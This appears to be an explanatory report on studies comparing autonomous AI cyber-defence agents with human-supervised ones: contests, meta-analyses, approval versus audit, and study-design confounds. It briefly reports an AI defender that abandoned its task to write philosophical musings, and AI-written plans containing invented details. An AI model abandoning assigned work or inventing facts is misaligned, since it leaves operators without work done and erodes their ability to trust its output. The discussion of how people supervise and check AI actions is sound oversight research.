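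| Contest | AI team's place | Known differences from the student teams |
|---|---|---|
| Western regional qualifier, February 2025 (8 hours) | 10th of 28 | The red team attacked Claude less aggressively |
| Western regional final, March 2025 (16 hours over two days) | 6th of 9 | Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras |
| National final, April 2026 (two days) | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 AI agents against teams of eight students, with different attackers |

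In the national final, the AI agents worked with little help from Anthropic's staff, so it is one of the few live tests of nearly fully automated defence. The AI team finished seventh, ahead of four of the ten student teams, all of which had won regional contests. A team of the same ability as the others would have a 5 in 11 chance (45%) of finishing seventh or lower. The result is therefore less clear than The Star's report that AI systems can't yet match the country's most promising computer science students.

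The choice of attackers makes even the ranking hard to interpret. Two members of the red team concentrated on the AI team and relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while the others attacked the students. The AI team's place may therefore reflect the skill of its attackers as well as the quality of its defence. Rotating the attackers among all the teams would have reduced this problem.

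The 2025 contests also exposed failures that a supervisor could probably have fixed quickly. One server displayed an animated text aquarium at login. The animation filled Claude's working memory, and the summary it passed to its next session left out that it had been trying to log in. In the qualifier, Claude eventually began writing philosophical musings and stopped working on the task. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these failures may no longer occur.

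None of the three contests compared the AI team with the same AI under human supervision. Organisers could do this by entering two copies of the system, one supervised by a student, and exposing both to the same attackers.

### Three teams against three

Unlike the student contests, NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise randomly assigned which teams received a prototype defence agent. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) reports on six teams, three with the agent and three without. A small simulated power grid supported each team's network, and the teams had to monitor it. The researchers collected the teams' own reports and measured how long their systems stayed up.

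This design compares people working without an agent to people working with one, so it can't show how the agent would do alone. Blakely and colleagues report that the test revealed ways to improve the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators. Their abstract doesn't include a figure for the difference in uptime.

Six teams could not have provided strong evidence in any case. An exact permutation test, which needs no assumption about how uptimes are distributed, shows why. If the agent makes no difference, then each team would have had the same uptime with or without it, and any three teams were equally likely to receive it. The number of ways to choose three teams from six is:

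6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

The most favourable possible result is that the three teams with the agent have the three highest uptimes. Chance alone would produce this one time in 20, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, where those teams have the three lowest uptimes, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The two-sided test therefore could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, however much the agent improved uptime.

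Eight teams can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70 = 0.029. Two more teams would therefore have made a significant result possible, but only if all four teams with the agent had done better than all four without it, or all four had done worse. A t-test can give a lower p-value with six teams, but it assumes a bell-shaped distribution, and six teams are too few to check that assumption.

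The teams also had orders to stop one another from completing their objectives. If the agent helped its team hold back a rival, the rival's result would get worse, and the gap between the two teams would overstate how much the agent improved its own team's result.

### Defence plans written by AI

AI can also help plan the defence before an attack begins. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen gave AI agents the same kind of task as 17 teams in Locked Shields 2025, a large NATO cyber defence exercise. The agents had to decide which systems to protect first and how to divide the staff.

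The researchers built five versions of the agent, from one with a simple prompt to one that could search documents and revise its plan with a war-gaming tool. They ran each version three times with each of three AI models and kept the best of each set of three responses. Three experts who had led national teams in the exercise then rated the resulting 15 plans.

The fourth version, to which the researchers had manually given selected background information, produced the best plan, which scored 7 out of 10. With GPT-5, this version also received full marks for its choice of what to protect. The fifth version added the war-gaming tool and did worse because it focused on technical details, some of them invented, and lost the complete list of systems to defend.

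The AI recommended teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. If the average real team had 200 people, the AI would have recommended about 30. That is probably too few, but the human average isn't the right size either, since the high-performing teams were 23% smaller than average, or about 154 people in this example.

Sarjakivi and Moilanen didn't have the human teams' plans, so they reconstructed the teams' main decisions from reports written after the exercise. The experts rated only the AI plans, so there is no human score to compare with the 7 out of 10. Nobody tried to defend a network with an AI plan. Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI can speed up planning but that people still need to check the results. The invented details and the variation between runs support the need for checking, but the study did not measure how much time the AI saved or whether checking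 improved the plans.

### A near case from puzzle competitions

The most important comparison is between AI alone and people working with the same AI, and it is easier to find outside defence. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles worth 7,700 points. In each puzzle, competitors looked for a hidden piece of text (a "flag") by breaking a code, attacking a website or analysing a program. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and got access to a chat assistant running on Claude models.

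The researchers also gave the puzzles to four autonomous agents, running each one with three of the Claude models available through the assistant in turn. The best of the 12 combinations solved 12 puzzles for 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95.

This result favours AI alone, but it doesn't show that the students made the AI worse. Tang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to work with or without AI, and more than half of the competitors were outside the study. The agents also had different tools and up to three attempts at each puzzle, each with its own spending limit.

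The tools could explain much of the gap. The four agents solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 puzzles when all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top two could install software and run any command, while the other two had restricted tools. Since the choice of tools could change the score by nine puzzles with no person involved, the chat assistant may have limited the students' scores as much as their own decisions did.

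The second-place result was also the best of 12, and half of the combinations solved three puzzles or fewer. An organisation that has to choose its system before an attack should expect a result closer to that of a typical good system than to the best result picked afterwards.

Tang and colleagues argue that the students were the main obstacle, because many wrote poor prompts and left out important details. The chat logs also show that the students in the loop often only copied text between the AI and the computer, with little checking. They typically came back with the output 23 seconds after the assistant suggested a command or code, and they rejected fewer than 1% of such suggestions. Yet many had said beforehand that they preferred to understand commands before running them.

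In a final test, the best agent's developers let a person give it hints or change its working environment on the five puzzles it had failed. The person and the agent together solved two of them, which raised the score to 5,700 points and would have won the contest.

In one of these puzzles, the agent kept trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its environment didn't have. A specialist told it to read the code instead, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. Both pieces of advice about the program required judgement, but the password list was only a file that the agent could have used by itself.

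The test could not have shown any harm from supervision because it covered only the puzzles that the agent had failed. The person could not have spoiled any of the agent's 12 correct solutions. The agent also got extra time with the person's help, but the developers didn't give it the same extra time alone. Some of the gain may therefore have come from another attempt rather than the human help.

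In a puzzle contest, the organisers' system immediately confirms whether a flag is correct, so everyone knows which five puzzles need a person's attention. A SOC gets no such confirmation when its AI closes an alert, so a supervisor would first have to find the mistakes among thousands of mostly correct decisions.

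## How people supervise automated defences

Supervising an AI is easier in most experiments than it is at work. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts judged 25 emails, two of which came with a deliberately wrong AI verdict, and those who saw the verdicts knew how reliable the verdicts were. An analyst in a security operations centre may check the same AI for months, find few mistakes, and never learn which approvals were wrong.

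Supervising AI at work also involves more than approving or rejecting its actions. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI programming agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. In a SOC, setting limits would include deciding in advance which machines the AI may isolate. Experiments in which participants can only approve or reject leave out most of these activities.

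### Why checking gets worse

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI wears down the abilities people need to supervise it. They describe several ways this can happen, some with much better evidence than others.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's answer, is the best-measured problem with human supervision. A person who has an AI's answer may stop looking for evidence, and seeing the answer first pulls their own judgement towards it. In Bono's trial, a wrong "harmless" verdict from the AI raised the share of analysts who missed an attack from 17% to 46%.

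People lose vigilance for a different reason. When the AI is nearly always right, close checking rarely finds anything, so their attention drifts. The rarity of mistakes alone may be enough to cause this, since people in an earlier email experiment missed more attacks when only about 1% of messages were malicious. Mistakes that give no outward sign make the problem worse. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and still felt confident. Some ran only generic checks, which could not have exposed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it. An AI that wrongly closes an alert also makes a mistake that gives no outward sign.

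Someone who has to approve 120 actions an hour has 30 seconds for each, which is rarely long enough to look up what a server does. The measured effect of workload on accuracy is less clear. In the login-alarm experiment, a higher share of false alarms made people about 40% slower without significantly lowering their recall, but each person saw only 50 alarms, too few to rule out a decline late in a long shift.

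Loss of skill is the hardest effect to test because it may take years to appear. An analyst who no longer investigates routine alerts gets less practice, but still has to take over when the AI fails on a difficult one. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but this does not show that analysts forget how to trace an intruder. A SOC could measure the effect by occasionally having analysts work without the AI and tracking how many attacks they catch.

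### When people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence on whether adding people improves on AI alone comes from outside cyber defence. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The results use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A negative g means the combination did worse.

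| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person is better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
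| The same, for tasks that create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means the average human-AI combination scores at about the 41st percentile for the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. A g of −0.54 means it scores at about the 29th.

In one experiment in the analysis, adding people to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The AI alone was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% on the birds. People working with the AI scored 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

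Two results from security work fit the pattern. The phishing agent did better than people working alone, and most ways of adding analysts lowered its score. Human editing improved Google's AI incident summaries, which were worse than the ones people wrote themselves.

The comparison is slightly unfair to human-AI combinations, because the baseline is whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI. If the two are equally good, the one with the higher score was probably lucky, and a combination that was just as good would seem a little worse.

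Newer studies show much the same result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign of improvement. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps the earlier one, so the result isn't evidence that collaboration has become less effective.

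Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis*, or 9%, came from experiments that tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

### Why the average does not settle the question for a SOC

An organisation deciding whether to keep its approval step needs to compare the combination with the AI alone, not with the better of the two. Where the AI is better alone, −0.54 is already that comparison. Where the person is better, the combination's lead over the AI must be larger than +0.46, because the person already outperforms the AI. The average of −0.23 therefore matters less to a SOC than knowing which case its own alerts fall into, which may differ between phishing emails and network intrusions.

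The form of supervision also differs. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. An analyst who decides on every alert works this way, but one who sees only the alerts that the AI passes on, or who watches while the AI acts, does not. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. *AutoAnalysis* later found better results in studies where people and AI divided the work, though those studies may have differed in other ways.

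Measuring only accuracy is another problem. Full review in Aljumaily and colleagues' model would count as a large gain on that measure, because it removes many more false alarms than real attacks. But accuracy doesn't account for the damage those attacks did or the harm done while an action waits for approval.

The results also vary too much for an average to be a good prediction for any one system. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between their results reflects real differences rather than chance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which a person working with an AI agent did better than the agent alone. It also says current agents have substantial deficiencies, so the AI may have been the weaker partner in these cases too.

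### An experiment that varied the supervision

Experiments usually compare one form of supervision with none. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a rare exception that compared four strategies. Its 48 participants supervised AI agents that operated live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved.

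The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop the remaining ones did not improve as much.

An invented example shows why the two effects need separate measures. Suppose an AI defender attempts 30 wrongful isolations a week and analysts stop 40% of them, so 18 take effect. If analysts review the plan beforehand, the AI attempts only 15, and analysts again stop 40%, so 9 take effect. Reviewing the plan halves the harm, although analysts are no better at catching mistakes. Researchers who counted only the harm might attribute the drop to analysts' vigilance, and an organisation might then spend money on a better approval screen instead of improving the plan.

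*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details. For example, an analyst might correctly approve "isolate the infected laptop", but the AI might then enter the payroll server's name in the command instead of the laptop's.

Chen and colleagues conclude that supervision has to alert people to the moments that need a decision in time for them to act, and that more human involvement is not enough on its own. This probably applies to cyber defence too, but their participants supervised agents doing web tasks with no attacker. All four conditions included some supervision, so the experiment can't show how the agents would have performed without it.

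### How to tell whether approval is real

A study arm labelled "human-in-the-loop" is in effect automated if the analyst approves everything. The same attacks and false alarms get through as with no analyst, and the approval step only adds delay. Comparing this arm with full automation would make supervision appear slower and no more accurate, even though nobody had really supervised.

Checking only a small share of requests is close to approving them all. If analysts examine one request in ten, approve the rest, and catch 90% of the mistakes in the requests they examine, they stop 9% of wrongful actions.

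Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose judging a system by its records instead of its settings. On their scale, a system in which a person approves every important action belongs to tier T2. It keeps that rating only if the logs show that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. If the logs show that reviewers approve requests by reflex, the system moves to the more autonomous T3. The proposal is a working draft for banks, but a SOC has the same kinds of records.

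| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Requests approved faster than anyone could read them | A request that waits 20 minutes in a queue may get five seconds of attention |
| Edit rate | Whether reviewers engage with the details | A simple yes-or-no isolation may leave nothing to edit |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers who never refuse an AI that is sometimes wrong | Reviewers may reject the wrong requests |
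| Planted wrong proposals | The share of mistakes that reviewers catch | Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |

The rejection rate is especially easy to misread because it doesn't show whether the analyst rejected the right proposals. Suppose 10% of the AI's proposals are wrong, and a careful analyst rejects 70% of those and 5% of the correct ones. The analyst then rejects 11.5% of all proposals (7% + 4.5%). Someone who rejected 11.5% of proposals at random would have the same rejection rate but catch only about 11.5% of the mistakes.

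To compare how well reviewers catch errors, Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting incorrect but harmless actions, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many each reviewer catches. A useful estimate requires a fair number of these tests. If an analyst catches 14 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

The planted mistakes can also change the behaviour they measure. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends them partly because regular exposure to faults keeps reviewers alert. Supervisors in a study where one proposal in ten is wrong may therefore be more attentive than those in a SOC where one in 1,000 is wrong. Ghanem also wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which would keep the AI from influencing their judgement but would take more time.

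Planted mistakes would also have helped in the university puzzle contest, where students rejected fewer than 1% of their AI's suggestions. The low rate alone doesn't show that the students were careless, because most of the suggestions may have been harmless.

### Approving every action or auditing a sample

Ghanem argues that people who have to approve many actions stop checking them, and would catch more mistakes by auditing a sample after the AI has acted. The argument applies only to actions within limits that an accountable person has set in advance. Under such limits, an AI could isolate a live machine without a person's prior approval only if the organisation had tested a way to restore it automatically.

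Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions a day, 50 of them wrong, and one analyst has 400 minutes to review them. Reviewing every action would leave an average of 24 seconds for each, so the approvals would have to be poor.

| | Approve every action | Audit a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 1,000 | 80 |
| Time for each | 24 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Wrong actions the analyst sees | 50 | 4 |
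| Wrong actions caught | Depends on what 24 seconds can reveal | 3.6, if careful review catches 90% |

The audit catches about 7% of the wrong actions, so approval does worse only if analysts catch a smaller share when they spend 24 seconds on each action. More generally, auditing a random sample catches more mistakes than approval only if analysts find more mistakes per minute when they work slowly. An analyst who approves by reflex might well catch less than 7%. But analysts in Bono's trial, who had perhaps two minutes for each email, rejected 46% of the agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts, so it isn't obvious that they would catch less than 7% in 24 seconds.

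Audits can also help prevent later mistakes, a benefit the catch rate doesn't include. The auditor has about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 50 wrong actions. If all 50 have the same cause, such as the AI mistaking a backup program for data theft, correcting it could prevent the same 50 mistakes the next day. Approval offers the same benefit if the analyst notices the pattern.

An audit finds a mistake only after the AI has made it. This may be acceptable if the mistake disconnected a laptop for an hour, but not if it wiped a server.

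Ghanem presents the claim as an untested hypothesis that older research on automation predicts. The proposed test would raise the number of actions while keeping the AI's error rate constant. If approval caught the same share of mistakes at the higher volume, the hypothesis would be wrong.

### Why practitioners want to keep approval

People who work in security operations centres mostly want to keep a person in the loop. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models, and a majority preferred that the models assist with triage rather than automate it.

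One reason for human review was local knowledge. A SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. This is a good argument for review today, but it would be weaker if the organisation gave the AI its backup schedule. Many interviewees blamed such errors on their SOC's failure to supply the right data.

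Practitioners also worried about attacks unlike anything in a model's training data and about who would be responsible for a mistake. One security chief asked how a customer would react if it learned that ransomware had encrypted its files because of an AI's error.

Others wanted more automation. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a mistakenly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to some alerts, such as when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Managers tended to stress the value of automation, while analysts tended to stress the need for checking. Analysts see the AI's mistakes more closely, but they may also be worried about losing their jobs.

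Almost everyone rated over-reliance as the most serious risk they discussed, ahead of invented facts and leaks of private data. A few admitted that they didn't always check the AI's output. The manager with the backup problem said that when the tool works well, people "skip the review, because it's easier", and keep skipping it until review disappears without anyone having decided to remove it. Thurner and colleagues also list tiredness, time pressure, lack of expertise and a weaker sense of personal responsibility among the causes.

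These are opinions from volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, and some of the interviews predate much stronger models. The opinions explain why organisations keep human approval but don't measure how well it works.

The practitioners' preferred design may also add to the problem they fear most. A majority wanted the AI to lean towards false alarms and have people make the final check, because a missed attack does more harm than an unnecessary review. But this gives analysts more alerts to read and makes a larger share of them false, and people are most tempted to stop checking under those conditions. A SOC that follows this advice would need enough analysts to handle the extra alerts, and would need to plant mistakes regularly to test whether they are still reading them.

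## Other differences between the systems compared, and sample size

Most comparisons of supervised and automated defence cannot isolate the effect of supervision, because the two systems differ in more than who makes the final decision. For example, many practitioners want a person to check the AI and also want the AI to lean towards false alarms. If a SOC made both changes and then contained more attacks, it could not tell which one had helped.

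### The same AI with different authority

An organisation considering an approval step needs to know the effect of changing only a person's authority over the AI, with the AI itself kept the same. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer services, treats authority as separate from capability. For example, an AI that learns to choose its own diagnostic searches becomes more capable but gains no authority to change anything. A simple program with one preapproved recovery action has some authority, though very little capability.

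Let Y be the share of attacks contained, and let S stand for everything about the system except the person's authority. Then:

effect of approval = Y(approval, S) − Y(alone, S)

A study that compares a new supervised system (S₁) with an older automated one (S₀) measures something else:

Y(approval, S₁) − Y(alone, S₀) = [Y(approval, S₁) − Y(alone, S₁)] + [Y(alone, S₁) − Y(alone, S₀)]

Suppose a supervised system with a newer AI contains 85% of attacks, and an automated system with an older AI contains 75%. If the newer AI would have contained 88% by itself, the better AI increased containment by 13 percentage points and the human approval step reduced it by 3.

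Outside cyber defence, *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) comes close to varying only the person's role. It tests one AI research system in seven modes, from no human input to human approval at every stage. One mode lets people intervene only early in the project and another only late, so the comparison can also show when their input matters.

Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose a less demanding method. Researchers randomise, case by case, whether a person sees the AI's recommendation, and the person makes the decision either way. Comparing the two sets of decisions shows how much the recommendations help, and the AI's recorded recommendations show how it would have done alone. This suits triage, because an alert is malicious or harmless whatever anyone decides. It works less well for containment, because isolating a machine changes what the attacker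 does next, so researchers have to run an arm in which the AI actually acts alone.

### What else usually changes

*AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (Sudhakaran and Kshetri, 2026) compares two arms that differ in nearly every respect. In one task, ChatGPT received memory copies from 20 computers, 10 of them infected, and a one-sentence request to analyse them. Investigators in the researchers' own laboratory used established forensic procedures, such as checking files against malware databases. Only ChatGPT flagged harmless processes as malicious, which could be due to the model, the brief prompt or the missing tools. Sudhakaran and Kshetri recommend combining AI with human review, but describe testing that combination as future work.

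The same model name can cover different systems. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Boss of the SOC, a public set of 31 questions that an AI answers by searching the logs of two recorded attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% of the points at first, but 78.8% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. The other two GPT-5.6 models fell by similar amounts. The runs also differed in date and perhaps in OpenAI's software, so verification may not be the cause. A researcher could easily mistake such a change for an effect of supervision, as with the drift in Prinos and Brush's test bed.

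Information sometimes mattered even more. With no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.5% from the questions alone and 77.2% when it also received the answers to earlier questions in the investigation. A supervisor who passes on such findings could improve the result without judging the AI's actions.

Increasing the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per question raised GPT-5.5's score from 74.1% to 81.0%, but doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit to $4.20 made almost no difference. These limits exclude the cost of analysts' time. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5, more than twice the $2.10 limit.

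| What differs | Likely bias | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Favours the arm with the better one | Use one fixed version, on the same account, in the same weeks |
| Tools | Favours people with full forensic software over an AI with a chat window | Give the AI the same software |
| Permissions | An AI that may isolate only laptops contains fewer attacks but also does less damage | Allow the same actions in both arms, and change only whether a person must approve them |
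| Information | Favours supervision if only analysts know about planned maintenance | Give the AI the maintenance calendar |
| Spending | Favours supervision if analysts' time is free; favours automation if the AI gets extra attempts | Count both costs, and give each arm the same total |
| Threshold | Favours supervision if the AI alone has to use a setting chosen for human review | Tune each arm to the same limit on wrongful actions |

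Differences in information are the hardest of these to settle, because an analyst's unwritten knowledge, such as which manager always works at night, may be the main reason to have an analyst. Researchers should give the AI whatever an organisation could easily write down, and treat the rest as part of what supervision provides.

### Testing the checkpoint without the person

An approval step combines a rule that stops certain actions with a person who decides whether to let them through. The rule alone may account for much of the step's effect. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses et al., 2026) tested a rule by itself, using 200 closed incidents from a financial company's SOC. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each planned a response to every incident from a list of five actions, once with the SOC's rules in their instructions and once without, for a total of 800 plans. A fixed, non-AI program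 then deleted any action that would isolate or restore a machine without a recorded approval.

The program deleted 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) and edited 56% of the plans. It did not remove any step that the SOC's analysts had recorded for the same incident.

Much of this result follows from the study's design. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so the program could delete 431 restorations without removing a step the analysts had taken. The researchers had no approval logs, so they translated the analysts' recorded tasks into the five actions and used these as evidence of approval for isolations. The program therefore seems to have kept an isolation when the analyst had also isolated a machine. The 35 isolations it deleted match the number that the AI proposed and the analysts had not recorded. In a live incident with no analyst, there would be no approvals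 on record, so the same rule would delete every isolation. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show whether the deleted actions would have done harm.

*SOCpilot* also shows why both arms need identical instructions. When the rules were added to the prompt, the share of plans that broke at least one fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude. Mentioning the approval rule to the AI in only one arm may therefore change what it proposes before any person sees the proposal.

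A rule that works without a person has to rely on facts the software can check. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) gives the example of a ban on actions against a list of protected addresses. Testing such a rule with and without a person takes four conditions. These invented figures are wrongful isolations per 1,000 incidents:

| | No rule checker | Rule checker |
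|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 8 |
| Person approves | 12 | 6 |

A study that compared only the AI with neither a person nor a checker (20 wrongful isolations) and the AI with both (6) would attribute the whole difference of 14 to supervision. The person prevents 8 wrongful isolations without the checker but only 2 with it, because the person and the checker mostly stop the same mistakes. The relevant figure for an organisation that already has the checker is 2.

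*SOCpilot* includes a variant that sends the 466 actions to a person instead of deleting them. This variant would be a good way to measure what the person adds, but no analyst ruled on the requests.

### Easy alerts, hard alerts and workplace records

Records from working SOCs avoid the artificiality of an experiment, but organisations automate easy alerts and send hard ones to people. Suppose a SOC automates 800 easy alerts and the AI gets 2% wrong. Analysts handle another 100 easy alerts, with 1% wrong, and 100 hard ones, with 20% wrong. The analysts' overall error rate is 10.5%, about five times the AI's, although their error rate is half the AI's on easy alerts, the only kind that both handle.

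Two Microsoft studies used live records to measure the effect of adopting an AI assistant. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, across 95,522 incidents. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in the other. For example, if adopters' average time falls from 100 minutes to 77 while the other group's rises from 100 to 110, the estimated saving is 1 − 77/110 = 30%.

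The actual estimate was also 30%, but only from the third month after adoption, with no clear change in the first two. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from almost nothing to about 51%. Timing started when an analyst first opened an incident, so the estimate leaves out time in the queue. It also leaves out incidents that took more than 12 hours.

This design can identify the effect of Copilot on the organisations that bought it if their times would have followed the same trend as the other group's without it. That may not be true, because, as the researchers note, a SOC might buy Copilot because its budget has grown and might also use the extra money to hire analysts. The study can't identify the effect of authority, because analysts handled the incidents in both groups.

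In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) looked at four other measures, including the time to classify an alert about a possible data leak. Adopters became faster at classifying real leaks through the web portal, which people probably used, but not through the software interface, which automated systems probably used. A general improvement in the adopters' systems is therefore a less likely explanation. Extra analysts are still a possible explanation, because they would speed up only the human route. The two routes can't be compared directly as a test of supervision, because organisations chose which alerts went through each.

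Field data are more informative when an outside event changes how AI is used. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a US export-control order that made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to all customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. It compares programmers who had been using the model with programmers who never had. A similar event for a SOC would be a supplier switching off automatic isolation for every customer for three weeks. Because no customer would have chosen the change, a difference in containment would be easier to attribute to it.

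A SOC could also compare alerts just above and just below its own confidence cutoff. If the AI isolates a machine at 80% confidence or higher and asks an analyst below that, alerts at 79% and 81% are probably much alike but are handled differently. Comparing them estimates the effect of approval near the cutoff, but not far from it. Randomly assigning a small share of similar alerts to each arrangement would measure the effect more directly.

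### Why results go out of date

The AI in a comparison can improve much faster than the people. An analyst who checks every alert and has the final word raises detection only if they catch more attacks than the AI does, so a model released a year later could reverse the result.

The measured effect of AI on programming speed has already changed direction. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer on tasks. In a second experiment, begun that August, ten of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more.

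The second estimate is weak because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks because the tasks might be randomly assigned to the arm without AI, and one programmer completed none of the tasks in that arm. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger. Analysts used to automation might similarly avoid a trial arm in which they had to approve every action, and the remaining volunteers would then like checking more than most analysts do.

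Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance, some of them in cybersecurity. Fast-changing models and participants' growing experience with AI were recurring problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the length of a trial. This keeps model changes from affecting the comparison during the trial, but the result can still become outdated afterwards.

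Researchers can run a new model alone on saved incidents overnight, but to update the supervised arm they need new sessions with analysts, because analysts react to what the new model proposes. Comparing last year's supervised result with this year's AI-only result would mix the effect of supervision with a year of progress in AI.

### Zero wrongful actions in 100 runs

Even a perfect record can be consistent with a serious error rate. If an AI takes a wrongful action in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data still reasonably allow:

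upper 95% limit ≈ 3/n

For 100 runs the limit is 3%. Canale's trial had 16 automatic actions a day, so an error rate of 3% per action would mean about one wrongful action every two days.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate computer networks, applies this "rule of three" to its own design. It needs a few hundred runs of an arrangement to claim that the arrangement does damage in fewer than 1% of runs, and would need about 3,000 to claim fewer than 0.1%.

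The runs must also resemble the situations the claim covers. A hundred runs of one ransomware attack give little evidence of how a system would handle harmless overnight backups. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, adds that a finding of no harm depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. An experiment that records whether a server stayed up, but not whether staff could log in, might miss most of the damage caused by disabling an account.

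### Why 4,175 decisions are worth about 1,230

In Bono's phishing trial, 167 analysts judged 25 emails each, which makes 4,175 decisions. They are not 4,175 independent pieces of evidence, because a careless analyst tends to be careless on many emails. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

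Here m is the number of decisions per analyst and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same analyst. With m = 25 and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.4. The 4,175 decisions therefore carry about as much information as 4,175 / 3.4 ≈ 1,230 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 1.8 times as wide as it would be if all the decisions were independent.

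| Design, with ρ = 0.1 | Decisions | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| 167 analysts, 25 emails each | 4,175 | 1,230 |
| 167 analysts, 50 emails each | 8,350 | 1,420 |
| 334 analysts, 25 emails each | 8,350 | 2,460 |

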